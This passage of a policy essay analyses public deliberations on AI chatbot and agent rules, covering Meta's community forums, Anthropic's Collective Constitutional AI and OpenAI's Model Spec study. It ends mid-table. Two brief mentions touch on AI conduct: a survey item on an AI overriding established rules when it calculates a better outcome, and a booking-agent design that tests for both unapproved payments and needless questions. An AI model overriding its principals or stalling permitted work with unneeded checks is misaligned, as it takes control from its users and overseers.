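In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the Meta Community Forum. Each country had its own sample of 336 to 414 people, who met online for a weekend, talked in small groups in their own language and questioned experts. They rated 38 proposals, which the organisers had written in advance. Another 1,108 people formed the control groups. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, advise readers to treat the forum as "four independent deliberations".

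The polling company YouGov recruited the samples from its panels of people who signed up to answer surveys. Fewer than one in ten of those it first interviewed took part. The company then weighted the results by age, sex and education. Weighting, like a quota, corrects only for the traits it includes, so Chang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. The weights did not include chatbot use, and about 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

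With samples of this size, a gap between two countries has to exceed about 7 points, or slightly more after accounting for weighting, to be distinguishable from chance. The table shows some of the rules that a majority in every country supported after the discussion. Each cell gives the percentage in favour before and after, without subtracting changes in the control group.

| The chatbot should | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
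|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can see and delete them | 77.4 → 83.4 | 78.2 → 81.4 | 74.6 → 87.8 | 67.3 → 78.0 |
| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 72.5 → 78.2 | 77.7 → 77.8 | 69.5 → 76.6 | 67.6 → 72.8 |
| Give consistent, predictable answers if it is mainly for information | 70.9 → 75.8 | 63.2 → 75.0 | 69.9 → 74.8 | 71.2 → 75.8 |
| Be predictable and inoffensive by default | 66.0 → 73.3 | 60.9 → 65.5 | 68.4 → 66.0 | 62.8 → 67.1 |
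| Use the user's online activity to personalise answers, with permission | 83.9 → 83.2 | 58.6 → 58.4 | 71.6 → 79.6 | 67.7 → 70.6 |
| Use the user's emotional cues to offer support, only if the user knows | 64.1 → 68.0 | 67.0 → 76.3 | 57.8 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 61.3 |
| Stick to its task if it is a task-based chatbot | 49.9 → 51.9 | 52.5 → 59.0 | 52.1 → 62.4 | 60.8 → 67.5 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user knows | 52.7 → 63.4 | 53.3 → 57.9 | 45.9 → 61.5 | 47.1 → 51.7 |

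On other rules, a majority in at least one country was in favour after the discussion, but not in all four.

| The chatbot should | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the user's online activity to personalise answers (no mention of permission) | 69.6 → 65.0 | 32.6 → 32.1 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 46.6 → 43.4 |
| Let users interact with it in any legal way, whether or not they are informed | 65.3 → 63.7 | 50.1 → 47.3 | 50.2 → 47.5 | 46.3 → 41.8 |
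| Be humanlike | 47.5 → 48.2 | 41.9 → 39.6 | 37.7 → 53.7 | 39.4 → 43.4 |
| Draw perspectives from the country where its makers created it | 72.4 → 77.4 | 41.4 → 51.4 | 38.7 → 47.9 | 44.6 → 57.7 |
| Be free to offend some people if it plays an entertaining character | 52.4 → 45.7 | 37.5 → 44.8 | 42.5 → 49.2 | 45.1 → 52.7 |
| Stay in role if it has an entertaining personality | 41.6 → 47.9 | 40.8 → 48.5 | 41.3 → 56.2 | 42.7 → 58.3 |

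A split in this sense can be small. On offensive characters, the American majority was 7.9 points above the German minority, which barely exceeds the margin for chance. On personalisation, however, Brazil and Germany were 32.9 points apart.

Adding a condition to a rule often turned a split into agreement. When the proposal on personalisation required the user's permission, support was 26 points higher in Germany and 27 points higher in the United States, and all four countries had a majority in favour. Similarly, no country had a majority for having a chatbot draw on the views of organisations in the user's area regardless of those organisations' human rights records. With an exception for views that conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups, support after the discussion ranged from 56.7% in Brazil to 68.0% in Germany. The Swiss and Belgian panels wrote almost no exceptions into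 their recommendations, and these results suggest they may have missed a way to win wider support.

Participants agreed much less about details. Between 92% and 96% in each country wanted a chatbot to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but no option for how often it should do so won a majority anywhere. After the discussion, between 39% and 49% in each country favoured telling users once, when they first register, making it the most popular option in every country. Before the discussion, Americans had preferred a reminder with every answer. Support for that fell from 33.6% to 19% in the United States and from 21.6% to 6% in Spain. The Swiss survey found 90% support for always telling people plainly, but its question did not specify how often.

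Some of the majority positions also conflict. In Brazil, 63.7% wanted users to be free to interact with a chatbot in any legal way, and 78.2% wanted chatbots to avoid romantic relationships. At least 41.9% must have supported both. A chatbot can't follow both rules when an adult user asks it for a romantic relationship, and the ratings don't show which rule those participants would prioritize.

### Did discussion bring the countries closer?

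Participants answered 26 of the forum's questions on a numerical scale. The gap between the most and least favourable countries was smaller after the discussion on 17 of these questions and larger on the other nine. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The countries may have moved slightly towards agreement, but discussing the same arguments didn't lead them all to the same answers.

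Support for letting informed users use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, converged across the four countries after discussion. Beforehand, 25.7% of Germans and 37.6% of Brazilians supported this. Afterwards, support in all four countries was between 36.6% and 37.7%. German support rose as the shares of undecided and neutral participants fell, while opposition hardly changed.

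Spanish participants moved away from the others on whether chatbots should be humanlike. Their support rose by 16 points and their opposition fell by 7.9, so some opponents probably changed their minds, in addition to any undecided people who formed a view. German support fell slightly. Participants in each country deliberated separately and in their own language, so they may have heard different speakers as well as different fellow participants. A persuasive expert in the Spanish sessions could have caused a change that looks like a national characteristic.

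The samples also differed in age. Brazilian participants averaged 38.7 years old and German participants 51.6, and older Brazilians became warier of chatbots using personal data. But age can explain only part of the 33-point gap on personalisation. People over 54 made up 52% of the German sample and 19% of the Brazilian one, a difference of 33 points. That difference could produce the whole gap only if, in both countries, practically everyone under 55 supported personalisation and everyone older rejected it.

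The most and least favourable countries ended up more than 15 points apart on only four of the 26 questions. If Colorado and the United States differ about as much as Spain and Germany do, the Colorado poll's sample of 52 would usually be too small to detect the difference.

### What a pooled average would have hidden

Suppose Meta had treated the 1,545 participants as one group and asked them whether chatbots should use people's online activity to personalise their answers. Weighted by the number of participants in each country, support after the discussion would have been:

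(336 × 65.0 + 402 × 32.1 + 414 × 58.5 + 393 × 43.4) / 1,545 ≈ 49.2%

The corresponding figure before the discussion is 50.6%. The two overall figures don't show how much the countries differed. Nearly two-thirds of Brazilians were in favour, while half of Germans were opposed, only 32.1% were in favour, and the rest were neutral or unsure. A reader who saw only the overall figures would conclude that the public is evenly divided and that deliberation made no difference.

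The average also depends on which countries Meta chose. If each country counts equally, support is 49.8%. Without Germany it would be 55.6%, and without Brazil 44.7%. A company that treated majority support as permission to personalise by default could therefore get either answer by dropping one country. Meta picked these four because they have many Meta users, which is a sensible reason for a company but does not make their average a global opinion.

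National averages hide disagreements too. Before the discussion, Americans aged 44 and under were roughly 20 to 40 points more favourable than older Americans to several proposals on how people may use chatbots in relationships, including for romance. Most such gaps narrowed only slightly afterwards. On the romance proposal, the gap between younger and older Americans was far larger than the gaps between the four national samples. German men and women differed by more than 20 points on whether chatbots should be able to offend people. A rule with a narrow national majority may therefore have strong support from one half of the population and little from the other.

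Using a single country avoids the average, but the result can then depend on which country is chosen. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence users' views, uses the results of deliberative polls in the United States as its standard. It includes only the 393 American participants from Meta's 2023 forum. One of its topics is humanlike chatbots, on which American support rose by 4 points and Spanish support by 16. The same influence could therefore score differently on a benchmark built from the Spanish sample.

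### Five more countries in 2024

Meta held its next forum in October 2024 in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, with 887 participants according to Meta. The subject changed from chatbots to AI agents, which can carry out tasks for users as well as answer questions. The organisers again recruited each national sample separately. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, reports that the control groups had 1,033 members.

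Participants considered 19 proposals. They preferred agents that let users choose what the agent remembers, rather than remembering by default or asking only once. They wanted reminders that an agent can personalise its answers, and wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, they also wanted agents to tell users when the agents are picking up on emotional cues. In the 2023 forum, majorities in four quite different countries had supported similar conditions.

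Participants also supported humanlike agents that respond to emotion, and preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardised ones, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The study kept its five samples separate, but the centre's written summaries describe these preferences only for participants as a whole. They therefore can't show whether, for example, Saudis and South Africans wanted the same degree of tailoring, or whether a majority in each country supported every rule.

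The countries did differ on a more general question, whether AI has a positive effect on people's lives. After the discussion, the share who thought so rose from 77.2% to 88.7% in Nigeria, from 76.0% to 87.8% in Turkey, from 75.5% to 83.9% in Saudi Arabia and from 71.3% to 83.1% in India. In South Africa it hardly moved, from 62.7% to 63.8%, which left the country at least 19 points below each of the other four. An average across the five countries would have shown a substantial rise in optimism and hidden how little South Africa changed.

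However, a company could not predict a country's preferred rules from how optimistic its people are about AI. In the 2023 forum, 61.0% of Germans thought AI had a positive effect, compared with 54.4% of Americans, but fewer Germans wanted chatbots to use their online activity.

Even enthusiasm for AI may depend on what it is used for. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) examines a national deliberative poll that appears to be the Indian part of the 2024 forum. Before deliberating, participants were most excited about using AI to gather information and least excited about interacting with it socially. This is in slight tension with the forum's overall support for humanlike agents, although people can accept a friendly manner in a tool they mainly want for facts.

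### India and the United States on AI agents

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States discussed how AI agents should work. Five other companies, including Microsoft and the AI developer Cohere, joined Meta in the project, so the results were meant for more than one company's products. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to such uses if the agent had safeguards, such as needing the user's approval before completing an action.

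This is close to OpenAI's rule that an assistant should lean towards asking before it takes actions with serious consequences. The forum's version is more specific because it singles out medicine and finance as risky, but it leaves open whether an agent should ask before every step or only the last one. An agent booking a hospital appointment might have to share a patient's records long before the booking is ready to approve.

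In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries wanted agents to adapt to the user's culture, but by asking about cultural norms rather than inferring them from location or language. This preference weakens the case for national defaults, because an agent that asks could behave differently for two neighbours in Chicago or two in Delhi.

Neither Stanford FSI nor Meta gives percentages for these findings or identifies a rule on which the two countries disagreed. Broad agreement is plausible because permission was popular in the earlier forums. But "participants supported safeguards" could describe 55% support in one country and 90% in the other, a difference that would matter to a company deciding whether to make approval compulsory.

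### Smart glasses and a mistaken subtraction

Meta says it also held a forum on wearable AI in November 2025, with 550 people in India and the United States. The questions covered glasses that can record and process what the wearer sees. Stanford REAP carries a summary that highlights differences in the two countries' privacy preferences, so the two groups did not agree even though they shared an agenda.

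The 319 American participants wanted wearers to control what their glasses record. Support for glasses that process their surroundings and record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5% to 85.5%. Support for glasses that decide for themselves what to record fell from 18.2% to 16.0%, while opposition rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Participants still suggested exceptions, such as recording in an emergency or helping people with disabilities interpret their surroundings.

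Americans were less keen on a compromise in which the glasses choose what to record but interrupt the wearer to ask permission. Support was 41.3% before the discussion and 46.0% afterwards. Asking permission had been enough to win majority support for personalised chatbots in 2023, but not for the glasses. One likely reason is that the wearer can't give permission for everyone else in view, and participants worried about recording bystanders.

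Answers also depended on where people would wear the glasses. After the discussion, 83.5% thought people should decide for themselves how to use them in private, while 80.4% thought workplaces and schools should decide in their own settings. For public places, 67.9% preferred to leave the decision to individuals and 38.9% supported leaving it to governments. The same national sample therefore favored personal control in private and in public but institutional rules at work and school, so there is no single answer to whether Americans want one or the other.

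In its report on the American results, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compares participants' optimism about AI with that of Americans in 2023. It states that the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives fell by 9.7 points, from 54.4% to 47.2%, but those figures differ by 7.2 points.

The error matters because, with samples of 393 and 319, a change near 50% has to exceed about 7.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. A fall of 9.7 points would be clear evidence of declining optimism, but 7.2 points is just under the threshold. The answers from before each discussion are better evidence, since they dropped 11.6 points, from 49.8% to 38.2%. Americans had probably become less optimistic about AI by 2025, and that year's discussion seems to have restored some of their optimism.

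## Which public exercises have changed a model's written rules?

Public input has changed the written rules of two widely used families of AI models. Anthropic took a principle for Claude from an online vote by about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and OpenAI reworded parts of its Model Spec after about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers in 2025. Neither group was a deliberative panel in the sense used here, because the participants did not talk to each other. No local panel appears to have changed a company's specification.

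### A constitution by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Claude's constitution was then a list of short principles. The model wrote two answers to a prompt, an AI judge picked the one that better fitted a principle from the list, and training pushed the model towards the kind of answer the judge picked. A member of the public could therefore write a usable principle in one sentence, which would be much harder to do for the 84-page constitution Anthropic published in 2026.

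The organisers recruited a group of American adults meant to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants used Polis, the tool from Taiwan's first round of assemblies, to vote on short rules for a chatbot and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns, although the groups agreed on most statements. To choose principles, the team looked for support in both groups, using a score that multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Leaving out a small correction for statements with few votes, it is:

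consensus score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

Suppose 78% of each group supports one rule, while 99% of group A and 60% of group B support another. If the groups are the same size, the second rule has more support overall (79.5%). But the first rule ranks higher because it scores 0.61 (0.78 × 0.78) and the second scores 0.59 (0.99 × 0.60). The method favours rules that meet little opposition in any group. It left out both a rule that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty first.

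Staff then removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, merged similar ones and rewrote what remained as instructions for choosing between answers. For example, a statement that the AI shouldn't say racist or sexist things became an instruction to choose the least racist or sexist response. About half the ideas in the finished list overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

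Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and physical appearance. The models' political leanings were similar. So a company can train a model on rules from the public without making it noticeably worse, though these results don't show whether the voters would have liked the model.

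When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, to make Claude more understanding of people with disabilities and more accessible to them. The principle applied to Claude's users everywhere, though only Americans had voted in the experiment.

### How OpenAI turned rankings into edits

OpenAI began with pilot studies. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour along with proposed rules, and that their feedback led to some of the changes in the February 2025 edition. The company acknowledged that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

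OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the next, more elaborate study, which had roughly 1,000 participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. OpenAI showed each person between five and 20 prompts to which people might reasonably want different answers, rather than asking them to read the Model Spec, which is long. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

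*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's follow-up on the same data, reports that the researchers had built the prompts around 12 principles in the February 2025 text. These included the rules on fairness, expressing uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued.

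Each prompt came with four possible answers. A model had written three of them to represent different opinions about the ideal response, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the four and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For the manager's question, one criterion was whether the answer warned about the legal risks of discrimination.

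To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. On average, the participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

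The 80% agreement is hard to interpret. If agreement means putting two of the four answers in the same order, a ranker that guessed would still get 50%. OpenAI also notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the ranker read the text, so some of the agreement might have appeared even with a worse Model Spec. But the researchers chose prompts that were likely to divide people, so agreement on everyday requests may be higher.

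OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed edits. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for places where the crowd and the ranker differed and drafted changes to the text. The ranker ranked the answers again under each draft, and the system kept the drafts that brought the rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and then proposed edits, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported each edit, contradicted it or were unrelated to it.

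The researcher noticed things that the automated system missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read everything if the number of participants grows. The automated system is also partly circular, because the same ranker is used to find the gap and to check whether an edit has closed it. An edit could succeed because it suits the way that particular model interprets text, and OpenAI accepts that a different model might give different results.

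Finally, staff reviewed the proposals and continued to rewrite them, and participants had no vote at this stage. Staff weighed the crowd's preferences against safety policy, changes already under way and practical limits, such as whether a model can tell what a user intends. OpenAI said in March 2026 that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text.

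### What OpenAI adopted and what it turned down

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where the crowd wanted what the Model Spec already intended, and changes of principle, where it wanted something else. The company warned that it would be less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority.

The adopted edit with the clearest record clarifies the rule on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new text keeps the exception for manipulation and allows political content for an "unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic, politician, party or campaign.

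The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) contains the new wording and gives the example of a user who asks for a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election, which the assistant should write. Under the old wording, readers could have disagreed about whether a speech for one named candidate was "general". By the author's count, both versions score four out of five for concreteness, because each states who, when, what and an exception, so the count doesn't measure how the edit improved the rule.

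The clause is part of a root rule, which has the highest level of authority, so public input did change a rule at that level, but only to make it clearer.

When OpenAI announced the September 2025 revision, it credited the study with "several other improvements" but did not list them. One may be an example in the October edition in which a user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful. The assistant should write it, since "pseudo-scientific practices can be critiqued". This would fit the study, where criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas of disagreement between the crowd and the ranker, but the example could have come from elsewhere.

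Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI turned down both proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company rejected the first because it feared large-scale political targeting of individuals, and the second because it wanted more research and product work before allowing erotica.

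An example in the October text shows why a person who ranks answers one conversation at a time might disagree with OpenAI about political persuasion. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. Refusing him seems unhelpful, since he is an adult asking for arguments. OpenAI wants the assistant to give him information on his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but nothing tailored to him. If the model did tailor its arguments, anyone could get material for manipulating a 41-year-old father by pretending to be one.

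This is a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically, but the study gave participants no chance to consider it. They might have accepted the restriction after hearing the argument. They might also have replied that a campaign can hire a copywriter, and that voters shouldn't lose a useful service because of what campaigns might do with it.

OpenAI already agreed with the participants about erotica. According to the October text, users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec in May 2024, and OpenAI was exploring one. But the restriction on erotica remained at the system level, which users and developers can't override.

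The participants did not persuade OpenAI to give up a principle in any of these known cases. OpenAI clarified its wording where it agreed with them, put off changes it wasn't ready to make, and kept its position where it disagreed. Clearer wording can matter a lot to someone whose request a model used to refuse, but this evidence suggests that participants had more influence over how the rules were worded than over what they required.

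### Seventeen people per prompt

OpenAI's thousand participants outnumber the 40 to 150 members of most assemblies, but few of them judged any one prompt. Hitzig and colleagues kept 986 prompts after removing unusable material, and an average of about 17 people had rated or written criteria for each. If a third of them were American, five or six Americans judged a typical prompt. The other 11 or so would be drawn from 18 countries, an average of less than one person per country.

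The study therefore sampled people from many countries, but it could not have shown a difference between, say, Kenya and Japan on any particular prompt. Even with all the prompts combined, the average country outside the United States had about 37 participants, so chance alone could move a percentage near 50 by 16 points in either direction. OpenAI looked for preferences that participants shared, and it lists disagreement between them as something to study later.

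Participants had to read English, which makes the sample less international than it looks from the number of countries. In Chile, Mexico or Japan, people who can compare four long answers in English have probably had more education than their neighbours, and may well have used more American software.

OpenAI's choice of prompts also limited the results, because participants could disagree with the company only about subjects the prompts raised. A participant who thought the model should never discuss a user's employer, for instance, could not have expressed that view through the rankings unless a prompt raised the subject.

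OpenAI also didn't show participants the final edits, so they never confirmed that the new wording was what they had meant. Hitzig and colleagues could easily have asked them in a later test, which brought back 685 of the original participants together with 297 new ones from 31 countries, but the test had people rank new answers instead. In the February pilots, by contrast, people did review proposed rules, among other things.

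That later test used the participants' criteria to score answers to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring answer matched a given person's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one, the scores put about 75% of the pairs in the same order as the combined ranking. Part of that difference comes from noise, which averaging removes, and the rest comes from people whose preferences differed from the average.

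The manager's question about women shows how such differences can disappear. Participants supported both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that didn't scold the user, which a model would struggle to combine. The researchers also made a shorter version of the criteria, with up to four compatible ones for each prompt. For this prompt, it left out both the moral objection and the neutral tone. It kept the legal warning, a challenge to the stereotype, the business case for women leaders and a ban on encouraging job advertisements aimed only at men. These criteria are sensible, but they don't settle how the assistant should treat the manager, which is what the participants had disagreed about.

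Participants worked alone and didn't see the criteria others had written. No expert briefed them on how political targeting works or why a company might worry about emotional dependence on a chatbot. OpenAI says that participants did not weigh principles against each other and that future studies need more context and more time for deliberation. In Meta's 2023 forum, support for some rules moved by more than ten points after discussion, so a deliberative version of OpenAI's study might have produced different edits.

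### Criteria for political bias

The Collective Intelligence Project has since used an approach that doesn't depend on a company agreeing to change its rules. It asked roughly 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives in the United States what politically unbiased AI would mean. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that participants identified shared principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and that the process produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for evaluating models.

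An evaluation criterion differs from a rule in a specification mainly in who can use it. Only OpenAI can add a rule to the Model Spec, which directs OpenAI's models, but anyone can test any company's model against a criterion and publish the score. One hypothetical criterion is that an answer about gun control should give each side's best argument. A company could train its model to meet that criterion, copy it into its specification or ignore it.

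The organisation reports "over 70% consensus across political groups" on what counts as political bias. This could mean that over 70% of each group agreed, or only that the average was over 70%, which would be a much weaker result for a project about polarisation. The score that Anthropic and the organisation used in 2023 would have shown which was true.

The criteria on political bias are part of Weval, a wider system for evaluating models. The Collective Intelligence Project says Weval's evaluations influenced how companies tuned and released models in 2025, but it doesn't link that influence to these criteria or name a specification that changed because of them.

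Its Global Dialogues have a similar role at the transnational level. The organisation held six in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. In response to one question about model behaviour, only 28% agreed that an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculates that this would lead to a better outcome. That fits OpenAI's chain of command, which applies even when a model might judge the result differently. The organisation says Meta and Cohere, among others, used the dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. Again, the reported results do not include a written rule.

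### Public input in the current texts

The public had less influence on Anthropic's current constitution than the history suggests. When the company published the constitution in January 2026, it said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but it did not mention a public vote or panel. The 2024 disability principle was part of the list this constitution replaced, so it isn't evidence that the public shaped the current text.

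OpenAI said in March 2026 that many changes to the Model Spec had come from public feedback, including comment forms, published criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". Comment forms attract people who already care about the document, and the statement doesn't separate their influence from that of recruited participants. The release notes for the revisions between October 2025 and August 2026 cover subjects including mental health, teenagers and false premises, but OpenAI attributes none of the changes in them to a public sample.

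OpenAI also lists public feedback as only one of several regular reasons for revising the text, along with problems that staff find in testing, changes in safety policy and new products. An occasional study is therefore one influence among many.

### Level or method?

| Exercise | People sampled | What they judged | Contact between participants | Effect on written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Short rules for a chatbot | Voted on each other's statements | One principle added for Claude 3 |
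| OpenAI's pilots, before February 2025 | About 1,000 people | Model behaviour and proposed rules | Not reported | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| OpenAI's study, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four answers to each prompt | None | Clearer rule on political content and several other edits |
| Process on politically unbiased AI, 2025 | About 1,000 Americans | What counts as political bias | Described as deliberative, without details | None reported; produced 107 evaluation criteria |

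Anthropic made modest changes to its rules based on input from a national sample, and OpenAI did the same with a sample from 19 countries. There is no evidence here that the wider geographic range made OpenAI's results more usable, or that Anthropic's would have been less usable if the voters had all lived in one state.

An alternative explanation is that OpenAI asked about specific answers, whereas assemblies usually discuss AI in general. Specific answers do help people who have no opinion about chains of command but can easily tell which of four replies they prefer. But Anthropic's voters saw only one-line rules, not model answers, and one of those rules still ended up in Claude's constitution.

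OpenAI's participants wrote no rules. They gave rankings, reasons and criteria, and the company's researchers and models wrote the general wording. The precision of the clause on political content is therefore evidence of how OpenAI drafts rules, rather than of what ordinary people can write after looking at examples. The Taiwanese poll was similar in that participants gave their judgment but left the detail to officials and experts.

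In both exercises that changed a model's written rules, the convener owned the document. Anthropic could add a principle to its own constitution, and OpenAI could edit its own Model Spec. The ministry that convened Taiwan's poll had no such power, although the poll's participants also considered how a model should answer. Meta convened its forums, but their results informed its product teams rather than a published rulebook.

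Even when the organizer controls a model's written rules, a public exercise can change them only if its questions are about the model and the answers are in a form that the people who edit the rules can use. Anthropic needed one-line principles for its training method, and OpenAI needed evidence of where its text and people's preferences diverged. EPFL helped to develop the Swiss language model Apertus, but the format of EPFL's assembly had no place for rules about how a model should behave.

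This evidence doesn't prove that level is irrelevant, because two companies with different documents and methods are too few for a comparison. No company has run the same exercise with samples at several levels, though it would be fairly easy to do. If each of the 59 members of Liverpool's assembly had ranked the answers to 20 prompts, they could have covered about 70 prompts, with as many people ranking the answers to each as in OpenAI's exercise. A company could then check whether the rankings from one city region and from a worldwide sample supported the same edits.

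### The missing local panel

No report on the Camden, Liverpool or any other local panel describes a change to an AI company's specification. The local panels addressed their recommendations to councils and public services, and the companies recruited individuals online instead of consulting towns.

The closest examples of local input are evaluations of models' answers. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with the organisation Factum and grassroots groups to test chatbots on practical questions about voting. Most of the models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the question included the local context. In India, the Samiksha project has collected more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages on subjects such as farming and healthcare, along with over 100,000 human judgments of models' answers.

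These projects draw on knowledge that a national or global sample would mostly lack. They also found faults that a company could fix without changing its specification, because a rule that answers should be accurate and relevant already covers a voter in Colombo who asks where to vote. The participants were civil society groups and paid workers, not residents chosen by lottery. They judged whether the answers were good enough but were not asked what the rules should be.

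## What is lost when a recommendation becomes a rule for a model?

In the preamble to the Swiss assembly's report, members object to AI making decisions in their place. They ask for limits on what AI systems can decide on their own and for "a relationship of control rather than dependence". A company could turn these requests into a rule for an AI agent, but it would have to supply nearly all of the rule's content.

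According to the EPFL AI Center, the preamble condenses spontaneous remarks from the end of the assembly, so it is already one step removed from what members said. Members formally approved the wording of their issues, objectives and proposals, but the preamble is none of these.

### From a preamble to a booking agent

A woman in Lausanne might ask an agent with access to her bank account to book her a return trip to a conference in Vienna for under 600 francs, hotel included. The agent has to choose between train and plane, pick a hotel and decide whether a refundable fare is worth the extra money. Taken literally, the members' objection covers all of these choices, but an agent that referred them all back to her would save her very little work.

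The drafter therefore has to decide which decisions the agent must ask her about. A sensible list would cover those that spend money, commit her to a contract or send her personal data to somebody new. An exemption for small purchases would spare her a question about a five-franc seat reservation. But if it covered any payment under 50 francs, the agent could spend 200 francs in five payments of 40 without asking, so the limit should apply to total spending on the trip.

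The drafter also has to decide when the agent should ask the user for approval. If it asks before each payment, she may approve the train and later find that she can't afford any of the hotels. If it asks once, when the whole trip is ready, she can judge the total. The drafter must also decide what the user sees and what happens if she doesn't reply before the fare expires. The members' wish for control gives some support for showing her the price and the cancellation terms, since she has little control over a payment if she approves it without knowing them. The preamble doesn't cover when to ask. Participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents did want approval before an agent completes an action, but they were Indians and Americans answering a different question.

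Suppose she writes, "Just book it and don't ask me again." The panel's members wanted everyone to be able to choose whether to use AI, and handing over a booking could be one way to exercise that choice. But they also wanted to avoid dependence, especially among young people. The drafter could let adults waive approval for one trip, up to a sum they name. Of these three limits, only the age limit has any basis in the preamble.

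The travel company that deploys the agent might instead instruct it to pay without stopping, because customers who have to confirm a purchase sometimes change their minds. The members wanted AI to serve human beings, but this doesn't settle a dispute between a customer and a company's managers. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks developers above users, so a developer can lift any rule that a user can. A rule at a higher level would bind the company, but the user couldn't waive it either, so the drafter would have to put the rule at that level and write in the user's waiver as an exception.

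Finally, the rule needs a test. The assembly proposed an independent body to audit ethical compliance, but it did not supply the test itself. The test has to catch needless questions as well as unapproved payments, because an agent that asked about everything would never make an unapproved payment. It also needs enough trials. If an agent asks correctly in all of 60 simulated bookings, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 bookings without a failure, and somebody would still have to decide whether one unapproved payment in a hundred is acceptable.

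The table sets out one possible rule and the source of each part.

| Question | Wording of the rule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions count? | The agent needs approval to pay, sign a contract or send personal data to a new recipient. It may spend up to 50 francs a trip without asking. | Drafter; the panel's text has only the general objection to AI deciding for people |
| When does it ask? | It asks once, when the trip is ready, and shows the total price and cancellation terms. If the user doesn't answer, it buys nothing. | Drafter, with some support from the panel's wish for control |
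| Can the user waive approval? | An adult can do so for one trip, up to a sum they name, and can withdraw the waiver at any time. | Panel in part, for the concern about young people; drafter for the rest |
| Which instruction wins? | Neither the company that deploys the agent nor text on a website can change this rule. | Drafter |
| How can someone check? | Testers find no unapproved payment in 300 simulated bookings and no more than 15 needless questions in another 300. | Panel for independent checking; drafter for the test |

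By the author's count, the preamble's request scores zero for concreteness and the finished rule scores five. A different drafter could have written that the agent may prepare a booking but must always leave the payment to the user. That rule is shorter and at least as faithful to the preamble, but it leads to the opposite result when a user says "just book it". The members might well have disagreed about which rule they wanted, and either way the drafter would have decided for them.

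Part of the preamble doesn't fit in any such rule. Members didn't want AI in every area of life, and they urged people to keep their human friends. A travel company could respect the first wish by keeping a phone line answered by staff. Its booking agent can't do that, so a drafter writing only for the agent will leave the wish out.

### Keeping only what every group supports

The Swiss panel's members at least took a side on AI making decisions. Organisers who keep only the statements that every group supports tend to remove the rules that take sides. In this invented example, three groups of equal size consider five rules for the booking agent, and the organisers keep those with at least 60% support in each group.

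| The agent should | Group A | Group B | Group C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
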